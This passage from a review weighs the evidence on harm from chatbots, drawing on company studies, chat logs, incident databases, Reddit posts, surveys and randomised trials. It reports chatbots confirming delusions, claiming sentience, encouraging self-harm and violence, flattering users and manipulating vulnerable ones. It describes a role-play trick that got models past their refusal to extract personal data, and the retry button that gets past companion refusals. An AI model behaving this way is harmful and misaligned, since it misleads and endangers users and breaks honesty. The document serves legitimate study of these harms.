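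A test result can't reliably fill the gap. The updated model complied with OpenAI's policy in 91% of the self-harm conversations tested, and applying the remaining 9% to the 1.2 million would give 108,000. But OpenAI selected the test conversations for difficulty, so 9% is probably much too high for ordinary ones, and it includes minor faults. Any such rate would also be somewhat imprecise, because the clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

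### Claude conversations that could mislead

Anthropic's study comes closer to measuring a failure rate, because some of its measures depend on what the chatbot wrote. Sharma and colleagues, from Anthropic and two other institutions, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", by which they mean that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

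To protect privacy, the researchers used AI models to read the conversations. A Claude model removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure. The researchers saw summaries of groups of similar conversations.

Severe potential for "reality distortion" means that Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information. The software found it in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In one group of these conversations, users described being watched or persecuted, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", treating technical glitches and coincidences as proof. About one in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability in the user, but that figure, like OpenAI's, measures the user's state rather than how the AI responded.

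Averages over all conversations hide large differences between subjects. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about health and wellness, and under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. Anthropic's overall rate could therefore fall if more programmers used Claude, even if its answers to people in distress did not improve. For the same reason, a companion app built on the same model could have a much higher rate. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion, but this assumes that its users discuss the same things as Claude's.

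The study also found that in 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, in some cases acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. In 0.018%, they had acted against their own values. Some of these users had sent a personal message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The two groups may overlap. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures minimums, because someone who acts on bad advice may never return to mention it. But the figures are minimums only if the software raised few false alarms. If it wrongly found a distorted belief in one conversation in 2,000, those errors would be enough to produce the whole 0.048%.

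The published accuracy check doesn't settle this. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a person's rating. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a moderate case rated as severe would count as a match. The screening step also removed a little over 10% of the conversations it should have kept.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, though the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed. Users gave moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that relied on complaints or low ratings to find such failures would miss many of them.

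### Logs from people who reported harm

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied people who had already come to harm. The Stanford-led team obtained 391,562 messages from 19 people's conversations with chatbots. Some of these people had answered a survey about harm from chatbots, others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people who have suffered such harm, and journalists referred a few. The team left out logs that showed no sign of delusion.

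The researchers chose the remaining logs because they show delusional thinking, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how many chatbot users become delusional. It does document conversations that outsiders rarely see. About half of the logs involved invented scientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half the idea that the AI was conscious. In all but one log, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient.

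A Gemini model labelled each message using 28 categories. It found delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages and claims of sentience in 21.2% of the chatbots'. The paper says in one passage that more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were classed as sycophantic, and in another that more than 80% were. Either figure is hard to interpret without ordinary conversations for comparison. The sycophancy category included restating what the user had just said, which good listeners also do. The chatbots did this in 36.3% of their messages.

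The software was much less reliable on the gravest messages. It flagged 81 messages as suicidal and 133 as violent, but when two researchers read them all, they confirmed only 69 and 82. The model was therefore wrong about 15% of the apparently suicidal messages and 38% of the apparently violent ones. Moore and colleagues used only the confirmed messages to study the chatbots' responses:

- After suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4% of cases. It encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven cases.
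- After violent messages, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases. The paper's introduction says it encouraged violence in a third of cases, but the results section gives 17%.

In one exchange, a man believed an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wanted to kill its employees. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and, if he still wanted to, take revenge with her beside him. Bentley and colleagues' simulated conversations contained no glamorising of suicide, according to their model judge, so these logs provide some evidence that short tests miss active encouragement. But the 9.9% applies to 19 people selected because they had been harmed, and messages from the same person are not independent. The rate among all users who mention suicide could be far lower.

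Conversations went on for more than twice as long on average after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Chatbots may have kept people talking by flirting with them, or people who were already absorbed may have both flirted more and stayed longer. Most of the conversations (81%) were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, and the team had too little data to compare it with GPT-5.

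### Companion users who donated their chats

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample that didn't depend on people reporting harm. Earlier researchers had surveyed 303 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, and 167 of them agreed to share their chats. Nguyen and colleagues excluded fragments and transcripts that were entirely role-play, which left 114 transcripts from 110 people.

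Five people read the transcripts for signs of emotional overreliance, such as difficulty ending a conversation, leaving important judgements to the chatbot or putting it before human relationships. They found at least one sign in 63.2% of transcripts but in only 9.8% of users' turns, and they found visible harm in 12 transcripts (10.5%). Sampling error alone means the true share among similar donors could be roughly 6% to 17%. The harm figure is far above Anthropic's 0.048%, but the two shouldn't be compared directly because Nguyen and colleagues looked for a wider range of harm, on companion apps, in transcripts that sometimes covered months of use.

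Forty-five per cent of respondents did not agree to share anything, and they may have included those with the most painful conversations. Excluding role-play was reasonable for a study of users' real feelings, since a character's despair may be fiction. But a real attachment can develop inside a role-play, as shown by Sewell Setzer's conversations with a Character.AI companion, which his mother's lawsuit describes.

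### Psychiatric case notes

A doctor's notes usually include a professional's assessment of how the person was doing, which chat logs usually lack. Moore and colleagues describe a study by Olsen and colleagues, who searched a large collection of case notes from Danish psychiatric services and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role.

The 38 includes only people receiving psychiatric care whose chatbot use came up in an appointment and was written down. It leaves out affected people who never saw a psychiatrist, and probably many patients who did. Some of the 38 may also have been unwell for other reasons. A person in a manic episode may write to a chatbot all night because of the mania, and the notes would show heavy use and worsening health together. The researchers did not have the conversations, so they couldn't check the chatbot's replies.

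Calculating a rate of harm from the 38 cases would also require the number of patients who used chatbots and came to no harm. Medical records probably miss many of those patients, because doctors have little reason to note that a patient asked ChatGPT for a recipe, or even that it persuaded a patient to keep an appointment.

### What incident collections count

Incident databases gather reports of harm involving AI from the news, courts and regulators. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, took 1,331 incidents involving children from three of these databases and assigned each one a main cause:

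- 779 (59%) were human, organisational or contextual failures, such as using a system where it wasn't appropriate for children.
- 297 (22%) were misuse, most of it malicious.
- 196 (15%) were failures in a model's behaviour.
- 59 (4%) were failures of privacy or data handling.

These incidents involve all kinds of AI. In one, students in Spain used an app to make fake nude images of classmates. In another, a school's weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student.

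The figure of 196 excludes some cases in which a model arguably gave a bad answer. Jiao and colleagues assigned Sewell Setzer's case to the human and organisational group, as "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design". They also put the case of Snapchat's chatbot in this group, though the chatbot had discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Other researchers could reasonably call both cases failures of the model's behaviour. The coders' agreement on causes was only 0.67 (Krippendorff's alpha), and the team treats these results as provisional. Its conclusion that testing models isn't enough to protect children is plausible, but the figure of 779 depends partly on how the researchers defined the groups.

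The larger problem is that public reports pass through a filter. The expected number of reported incidents is roughly

N = n × p × r

where n is the number of conversations, p is the share that go wrong and r is the chance that a failure becomes public. A database supplies only N. If the number of conversations doubles while the failure rate falls by a third, the number of incidents rises by a third even though the product has become safer. If journalists become twice as interested in chatbots, N doubles without any change in the product. Jiao and colleagues found that incidents rose sharply after 2022, which all three factors could explain.

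The filter also affects which harms look most common. The collection contains 316 cases of sexualisation and 79 of addiction or compulsive use. Fake nude images of a classmate can lead to a police investigation and a news story, while a teenager's gradual withdrawal from friends usually leads to neither. Jiao and colleagues make the same point and state that "prevalence" in their paper means frequency among public reports.

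*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) found that companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents it studied from the same three databases. It also compared the incidents with companies' filings at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), where companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Half of the 1,901 incidents with filings both before and after them involved a type of risk that the company did not disclose at either time.

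Even when a company discloses a risk, it may describe it only in general terms. In November 2024 Google's Gemini told a student to die. Allmendinger and colleagues count this as covered because Alphabet, Google's parent company, mentioned that type of risk in its filings before and after the incident. Only 1% of incidents led a company to add wording about the incident itself. The comparison includes AI of all kinds, leaves out companies that don't file with the SEC, and can't give a chatbot failure rate. It shows that the public record depends almost entirely on people outside the companies noticing that something went wrong.

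### Eighteen months of Reddit posts

Many people who would never contact a journalist or a lawyer complain online. For *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from Google, collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. A language model classified 575,000 of them as being about harm from AI, and assigned 14% of these to psychological distress and about 13% (74,000) to privacy.

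About one post in ten was therefore about harm. This figure doesn't represent Reddit as a whole, because the researchers deliberately chose the 1,000 forums with the highest proportions of such posts. It also doesn't measure the share of users who were harmed, since one person can post many times, satisfied users have less reason to write, and the posts include fears as well as events. One poster had discussed intrusive thoughts with a chatbot, deleted everything, and was now "terrified" that the chats would leak, although no leak had occurred.

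Two researchers checked the filter's accuracy on 50 posts it had selected and 50 it had rejected. The published scores are consistent with 35 correct selections, 15 false alarms and one missed post. At that rate, about 170,000 of the 575,000 selected posts were not about AI harm. The paper reports that the filter found 97% of relevant posts, but that figure applies only to the sample, which had equal numbers of selected and rejected posts. In the full dataset, the filter rejected roughly nine times as many posts as it selected. If it missed one relevant post in every 50 it rejected, it missed about 100,000 and found closer to 80% of the total. This estimate is very rough because it rests on a single missed post.

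Reddit users were already discussing privacy before this period. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh, 2025) found that 1.2% of posts in the main ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and July 2024 (30,240 of about 2.5 million) concerned security or privacy. The 74,000 privacy posts found by Rowe and colleagues made up 1.3% of their collection. These percentages can't show whether concern has changed, because the two teams used different forums and definitions, and only Ali and colleagues included comments.

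Reddit is more useful for discovering harms than for counting them. The posts showed people grieving when a company withdrew or altered their AI companion, a harm missing from the expert list that Rowe and colleagues used for comparison. These posts came in bursts around particular product changes, so a company could have noticed them within days.

### What users say when asked

Surveys sample a defined group of people, including those who have had no problems, so they can be used to estimate how common an experience is. Their results still depend heavily on the question. Moore and colleagues cite a national survey in which 16% of American adults said they had used AI for companionship, while Nguyen and colleagues cite one in which 4% said they use chatbots for this purpose. The first figure includes past use and the second covers only current use, and respondents may also differ on what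 counts as companionship. Two surveys of American teenagers gave much closer figures for emotional support, 13% and 12%.

Caroline Figueroa and her collaborators at Stanford and Hopelab, a non-profit organisation for young people's mental health, interviewed 48 people aged 14 to 22. The participants valued chatbots because they were always available and seemed less judgemental than people, and some found the advice more concrete. But when one girl who was stressed about a class wanted encouragement, the chatbot suggested that she might quit. Another person complained that the chatbot treated minor quarrels as mistreatment. The researchers also heard of chatbots recommending severely restricted diets to people who had asked for healthy eating tips.

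Many worried about dependence, and one said her reliance had become "kind of unhealthy" and that she was trying to return to people. Such accounts can't be turned into percentages, but they show that a person can find a chatbot helpful and also fear its effect on her.

For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), Eom, Renner and Chinn interviewed 20 adults in November 2025, recruiting them through Reddit forums for people with AI companions. Several said their companions had introduced sexual or violent material they hadn't asked for. One, who had used a companion on the app Nomi to work through emotions, tried for weeks to stop it from bringing up a sexual fetish before deleting the companion. Another said the "retry" button eventually got past a refusal, typically on the fifth attempt. We would expect this when the system has some chance of failing to refuse on each attempt, and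 the button makes repeated attempts easy.

Safeguards themselves hurt some of these users. One felt punished when ChatGPT's tone changed and a badge appeared after she expressed a feeling. Others described having a familiar model replaced as a bereavement. OpenAI's count of users with heightened attachment would probably include some of these people, but it would not show whether they saw the attachment or its sudden end as the harm.

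A few users had complained to the companies. One said that a lead developer told people who reported problems that they must have prompted the behaviour themselves, and that the company deleted critical posts. A Replika user received a "wall of legalese" from a moderator who suggested the user had tried to get round the app's restrictions. Someone who had filed a disability discrimination complaint against OpenAI had heard nothing after more than a month. Eom and colleagues did not ask the companies for their side, and people who had given up on AI companions were unlikely to be reading the forums. If the accounts are accurate, though, some failures disappear from the record even after a user reports them, which is one reason r in the formula is small.

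### Denominators and outcomes

A failure rate needs a denominator, and a harm rate also needs to know what happened to the person.

| Source | Denominator | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's estimates | Weekly users | None |
| Sharma and colleagues | 1.5 million conversations | Only what users mentioned in the chat |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 114 donated transcripts | Only what was visible in the chat |
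| Moore and colleagues | 19 people who reported harm | Participants' own reports |
| Danish case notes | Unknown number of chatbot users | Clinicians' notes |
| Incident collections | None | Whatever became public |
| Reddit posts | Posts, not users | Authors' own accounts |
| Surveys | People asked | Self-reports, usually without the conversation |

OpenAI and Anthropic can count conversations but usually do not know what happens to a person after the chat ends. Hospitals, which can see that a patient is getting worse, seldom have the chat logs. Linking the two kinds of record would require knowing who wrote each message, which Anthropic's method conceals to protect its users. Researchers could ask people for permission to link their records, but those with the most to hide may refuse, and surveys cannot include people who have died.

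The most serious outcomes, such as suicide, are rare. At the world suicide rate, researchers who followed 100,000 chatbot users for a year would expect about nine suicides. If chatbots raised the rate by 10%, the researchers would expect about ten, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. Milder outcomes such as loneliness are common enough to measure in much smaller groups. But loneliness may also lead people to use chatbots more, so even complete records of their conversations and health would not show whether chatbot use caused the loneliness or resulted from it.

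## Randomised experiments with users

Researchers can test whether chatbot use causes loneliness or results from it by randomly assigning people to different chatbots. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in loneliness, illness, income and everything else, including things nobody measured. Any later difference between the groups comes from the assigned chatbot or from chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

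Random assignment gives this protection only for what the researchers assigned. If participants decide how long to chat, comparing heavy users with light ones has the same weakness as a survey. The result also depends on what the comparison group did. A trial comparing a warm chatbot with a cold one can't show whether people would have been better off with no chatbot.

### Loneliness and heavy use

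*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people exchanged over 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have open-ended, non-personal or personal conversations. None of the assigned conditions significantly affected loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

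Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign how much each person used it. Participants who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more drawn to it, were also more dependent on it, but this is a correlation too. To test whether heavy use causes harm, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different amounts of use, such as ten minutes or two hours a day.

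The lack of significant effects doesn't show that chatbots are harmless either. Everyone in the trial used one, so the researchers could only compare different ways of using them. They could also have missed small differences. A trial with about 327 people in each of the text and voice groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores typically vary) and would often miss a smaller one.

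### Warm and cold versions of one chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, varied the chatbot's behaviour more sharply. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, they altered the internal activity of an open model to set how friendly it was. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at +1 it joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user's life. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings, to emotional or political conversations, and to a model with or without memory of earlier chats. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

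The table gives the average effects of a warm chatbot compared with a cold one, and of emotional conversations compared with political ones. All figures except those for emotional health are in points on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm instead of cold | Emotional instead of political |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
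| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 | −0.06 |

People also felt 6.0 points sadder when conversations with a warm chatbot ended, and this sadness grew over the month. Participants rated the warm chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold one after the first session, but only 4 points more after the twentieth. Companies that train models on people's reactions to single conversations would therefore overestimate how much users will like a warm chatbot later.

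Attachment was strongest at a moderate setting of +0.5, and the most effusive version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about +0.28, so ordinary chatbots may already be fairly close to the setting that produces the most attachment.

Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations. This null result is much more informative than the one from MIT and OpenAI because it rules out all but a very small average effect over a month of short daily chats. Emotional conversations left people slightly worse off than political ones. Compared with people who had talked to the chatbot only once, those who discussed politics had improved and those who discussed emotions had not changed. This comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to have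 one conversation or a month of them.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who became sadder about parting from the chatbot while liking it less, a pattern they treat as a sign of dependency. They found it in 23% of participants, but a quarter would have shown it if both trends had gone up or down at random. The comparison between randomised groups is better evidence. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, which implies a rise from roughly 21% to 25%. The researchers tested only for an increase, and the result would have been borderline if they had also tested for a decrease. The evidence was stronger for a warm chatbot combined with emotional conversations, with one more person showing the pattern for every 11.

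Most of these measures are self-reported. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Warm and cold chatbots did not differ significantly on average on this behavioural measure.

Memory had little effect on attachment or wellbeing, although participants clearly noticed it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, examined memory and personalisation more directly. In the study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. The chatbot either remembered earlier sessions, had a summary of the person's answers to a long questionnaire, or had neither. Personalisation affected how people shared information and sought advice. But how close they felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, changed mainly with repeated use, whichever version they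 had. Because every group had five days of conversations, the study has no randomised comparison for the effect of repeated use.

### Following a chatbot's advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes another trial by the UK AI Security Institute, in which 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o only once, for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Giving the model personal details about the user raised that share from 73.6% to 77.7%.

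People followed advice with serious consequences about as often as trivial advice. Even among those who described their problem as very severe, 62% did what the chatbot suggested. Bad advice does more damage when users follow it. However, participants may have exaggerated to please the researchers, and many would probably have taken some obvious steps anyway, such as going for a walk.

Discussing a problem left people 0.09 standard deviations lower in wellbeing than discussing a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Luettgau and colleagues also found that within those few weeks, about 6% to 8% of people moved into the range that suggests clinical depression or anxiety on a short questionnaire. The rate was about the same in the hobby group, but without that comparison, such changes in a company's records might look like evidence of harm. If the nine groups in the trial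 were equal in size, the hobby group had only about 256 people, so a true difference of two or three percentage points could easily have gone undetected.

### Agreement and the willingness to apologise

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on sycophancy with 2,405 Americans. Before these experiments, the researchers found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

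In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read an answer that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The sycophantic version of the chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models did. All three experiments measured the effects straight afterwards.

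| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, varying the stated author | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare average scores on a seven-point scale. In the live chat, agreement raised people's belief that they were in the right from about 4.2 to 5.2 and lowered their willingness to make amends by half a point. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where people had no history with the other person. Participants also wrote to the other person. Of those who had received agreement, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

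Neither a friendly tone nor telling participants that a person had written the answer changed these effects, although participants trusted the answer more when they were told this. People rated sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return, which helps explain why training on user ratings can reward flattery.

The experiments had no neutral condition, which is the main difficulty in interpreting them. One group received approval and the other disapproval, so part of the gap between them could come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral answers but found that people often took them as approval.

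It is also less clear who was at fault in the live chats, because nobody had judged those conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that they chose fairly minor, ambiguous ones to avoid causing distress, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. In the imagined disputes, outsiders had already agreed who was at fault. None of the experiments checked whether participants later made up with their friends.

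### Chatbots designed to collect personal information

For privacy, researchers have randomised what the chatbot tries to find out. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, made by giving three open models four sets of instructions:

- The benign chatbot had only an ordinary instruction to chat with users.
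- The direct chatbot asked for personal details at every turn.
- The user-benefit chatbot first gave a useful answer, then asked for details.
- The reciprocal chatbot also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

The chatbots instructed to collect information obtained significantly more of it than the benign ones. The reciprocal strategy worked best, although Zhan and colleagues had expected the user-benefit strategy to do so. People also considered the reciprocal strategy less of a privacy risk than the other two and rated it almost the same as the benign chatbot in many respects, so a user's unease is a poor safeguard.

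The models initially refused to ask for personal details, but the researchers got round this by telling them to play a detective who builds profiles. Two of the three models are small enough to run without a large server, so anyone who can write a paragraph of instructions could make a similar chatbot. The experiment can't show how many apps do this, or whether warmth alone would have the same effect, because the reciprocal chatbot both sympathised and asked questions. Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbot, which had no instructions to collect anything, made people only slightly more comfortable sharing information.

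### Trials that found benefits

Researchers built the chatbot Therabot to treat mental illness. In a 2025 trial by Heinz and colleagues, 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either used it for four weeks or joined a waiting list. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition*, a review, reports that symptoms of eating disorders fell significantly more among Therabot users, at the end of treatment and at the eight-week follow-up. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* stresses that the people in the eating-disorder group were at risk but had no established disorder. *The Digital Mirror*, a review of generative AI in mental health care, counts the trial among the most relevant evidence on chatbot therapy.

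Part of the benefit of Therabot may have come from attention and hope. Its users had something to do each day and a reason to expect improvement, while people on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing. A diary or a weekly phone call could also provide attention and hope, so researchers would have to give the control group something comparable to measure what the chatbot itself adds.

Some good evidence also supports older therapy chatbots. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies and finds consistent short-term reductions in depression but mixed results for anxiety. In the first randomised trial, college students used a chatbot called Woebot for two weeks, while a comparison group received only information. The Woebot group's depression scores improved by about 0.44 standard deviations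 more, which would put the average user ahead of about two-thirds of the comparison group. Anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups.

A purpose-built system in a supervised trial differs from a consumer product in who uses it, for how long and for what. More than 70 specialists spent over 100,000 hours refining Therabot, and its trial enrolled people with particular conditions for a fixed period. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week test on American college students of Flourish, a well-being app whose chatbot holds brief conversations and leads users into short exercises. Almost anyone can talk to ChatGPT or Character.AI about almost anything for months, without anyone first checking whether they are ill. Therabot's results are therefore not evidence that a therapist character on a companion app helps people, nor do that character's failures count against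 Therabot.

The evidence that general-purpose chatbots benefit users is much weaker. Neither of the UK trials found a lasting improvement from personal conversations. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports that people felt less lonely after each daily session with a companion chatbot, and were significantly less lonely than the control group on four of seven days. However, the researchers analysed only people who completed all seven days, which loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment provides. If people who found the chatbot useless dropped out, the remaining users would look less lonely even if it had helped nobody.

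In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, a pilot with 185 adults, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) gave one group a therapy chatbot, another ChatGPT and a third neither. With about 62 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, which is larger than Woebot's effect on depression.

### Harms too rare for a trial

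Trials can easily miss rare harms. Suppose that a chatbot causes a severe breakdown in one user in 10,000. A trial with 1,000 participants would have about a 10% chance of seeing even one case. The trial by MIT and OpenAI, the two UK trials and Google DeepMind's had 6,303 participants in total, so we would expect about 0.6 cases across all of them, even if every participant had used the chatbot for long enough to be at risk. Among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, the same rate would mean 80,000 people having a severe breakdown.

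A single breakdown in a trial wouldn't settle the question either, because people who don't use chatbots also have breakdowns. If the rate without a chatbot were one in 10,000 and a chatbot doubled it, a trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

Even trials designed to study safety are small. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a two-week comparison of a generative AI version of Woebot with a rule-based version. The generative version had 81 users. Even if none of them came to serious harm, the true rate could still be nearly 4%, based on the rule of three's approximate 95% upper confidence limit. Researchers did not follow anyone up after the two weeks.

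Rare benefits are just as hard to detect. A chatbot that persuaded one suicidal user in 10,000 to call a friend would probably show no effect in any of these trials.

### Who takes part, and what researchers measure

Researchers who run trials, like those who simulate users in crisis, tend to avoid exposing vulnerable people to an unproven chatbot. Partly for ethical and safety reasons, Luettgau and colleagues recruited members of the general public and gave each participant a single conversation. They warn against applying their results to vulnerable people who use chatbots for long periods. Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants throughout. Participants in both studies had much shorter conversations than those described in the lawsuits.

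Researchers also make the chatbot safer before or during a trial, while users of a consumer product may get a version without those changes. Luettgau and colleagues had a second model check every reply from GPT-4o and replace any that looked harmful. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. Instructing GPT-4o to follow safer practice did not reduce the number of such replies. The filter was the right choice for the participants, but because of it the trial can't show how the replaced replies would have affected them. In a pilot for the Google DeepMind study, the model sometimes made conversations more emotional, so Akbulut and colleagues changed its instructions before the main trial.

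As a result, the trial that enrolled people with major depression tested a system built for them, while the larger trials of general-purpose models mostly recruited the general public for brief conversations. None of these trials tested months of heavy consumer chatbot use by someone who is ill or in crisis, which is what many of the lawsuits describe.

Because severe harm is rare and researchers must try to prevent it, they measure substitutes such as sadness at the end of a chat, a questionnaire score or an intention to apologise. Medical researchers similarly measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes, but they have long experience of how well blood pressure predicts strokes. Nobody yet knows how well sadness about leaving a chatbot predicts severe harm. It could be an early sign of dependence, or it could be more like the sadness people feel when they finish a good television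 series.

Averages can also hide severe harm to a few people. If a chatbot lowered the emotional health of one user in 1,000 by a catastrophic five standard deviations and left everyone else unchanged, the average would fall by 0.005 standard deviations, a tenth of the margin of error in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

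## Changing the model and its memory to prevent harm

Companies have changed their chatbots without waiting for trials large enough to measure severe harm. They can retrain a model, pass difficult conversations to another model, or control which memories it receives. The best-documented changes concern sycophancy, because OpenAI has explained how one round of training made ChatGPT flatter its users and how the company tried to undo this.

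### How training on approval can produce flattery

In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines scores for correctness, safety, helpfulness and whether users like an answer, so what the model learns depends on how much weight each score has.

Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. A flattering answer scores one point lower than an honest one for accuracy and helpfulness combined, but two points higher in users' ratings. If users' ratings have a weight of 20%, the flattering answer is 0.4 points behind overall (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2), and training discourages it. If they have a weight of 40%, it is 0.2 points ahead, and training makes flattery more likely, even though nobody chose that result.

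Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate how much the model changes. In an idealised version of the training, the probability of an answer y becomes

P(y) = P₀(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z

P₀ is the answer's probability before this training, r is its score and β measures how strongly the training favours high scores. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This training strengthens or weakens tendencies the model already has. For example, if a model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time and agreement scores one point higher than correction, agreement rises to about 40% at β = 1 and 65% at β = 2. If correction scores one point higher instead, agreement falls to about 8% at β = 1.

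The researchers tested how often agreeing answers scored higher than correcting ones, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. A model wrote 64 answers of each kind to every question, and publicly available scoring models rated them. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. Training on preferences therefore often moves a model towards correct answers, at least when a question has one.

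Training a model on public ratings can also teach it to manipulate some users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A company that checked only average ratings could easily miss the manipulation.

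### The update OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, over 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon complained about absurd flattery. When one asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish a test that removed one change at a time.

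The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, which covered subjects such as maths, coding and personality. In a trial with a small share of users, people preferred it to other versions. Four employees told New York Times reporters that these users were also more likely to come back daily. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) note in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that Anthropic, a rival company, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

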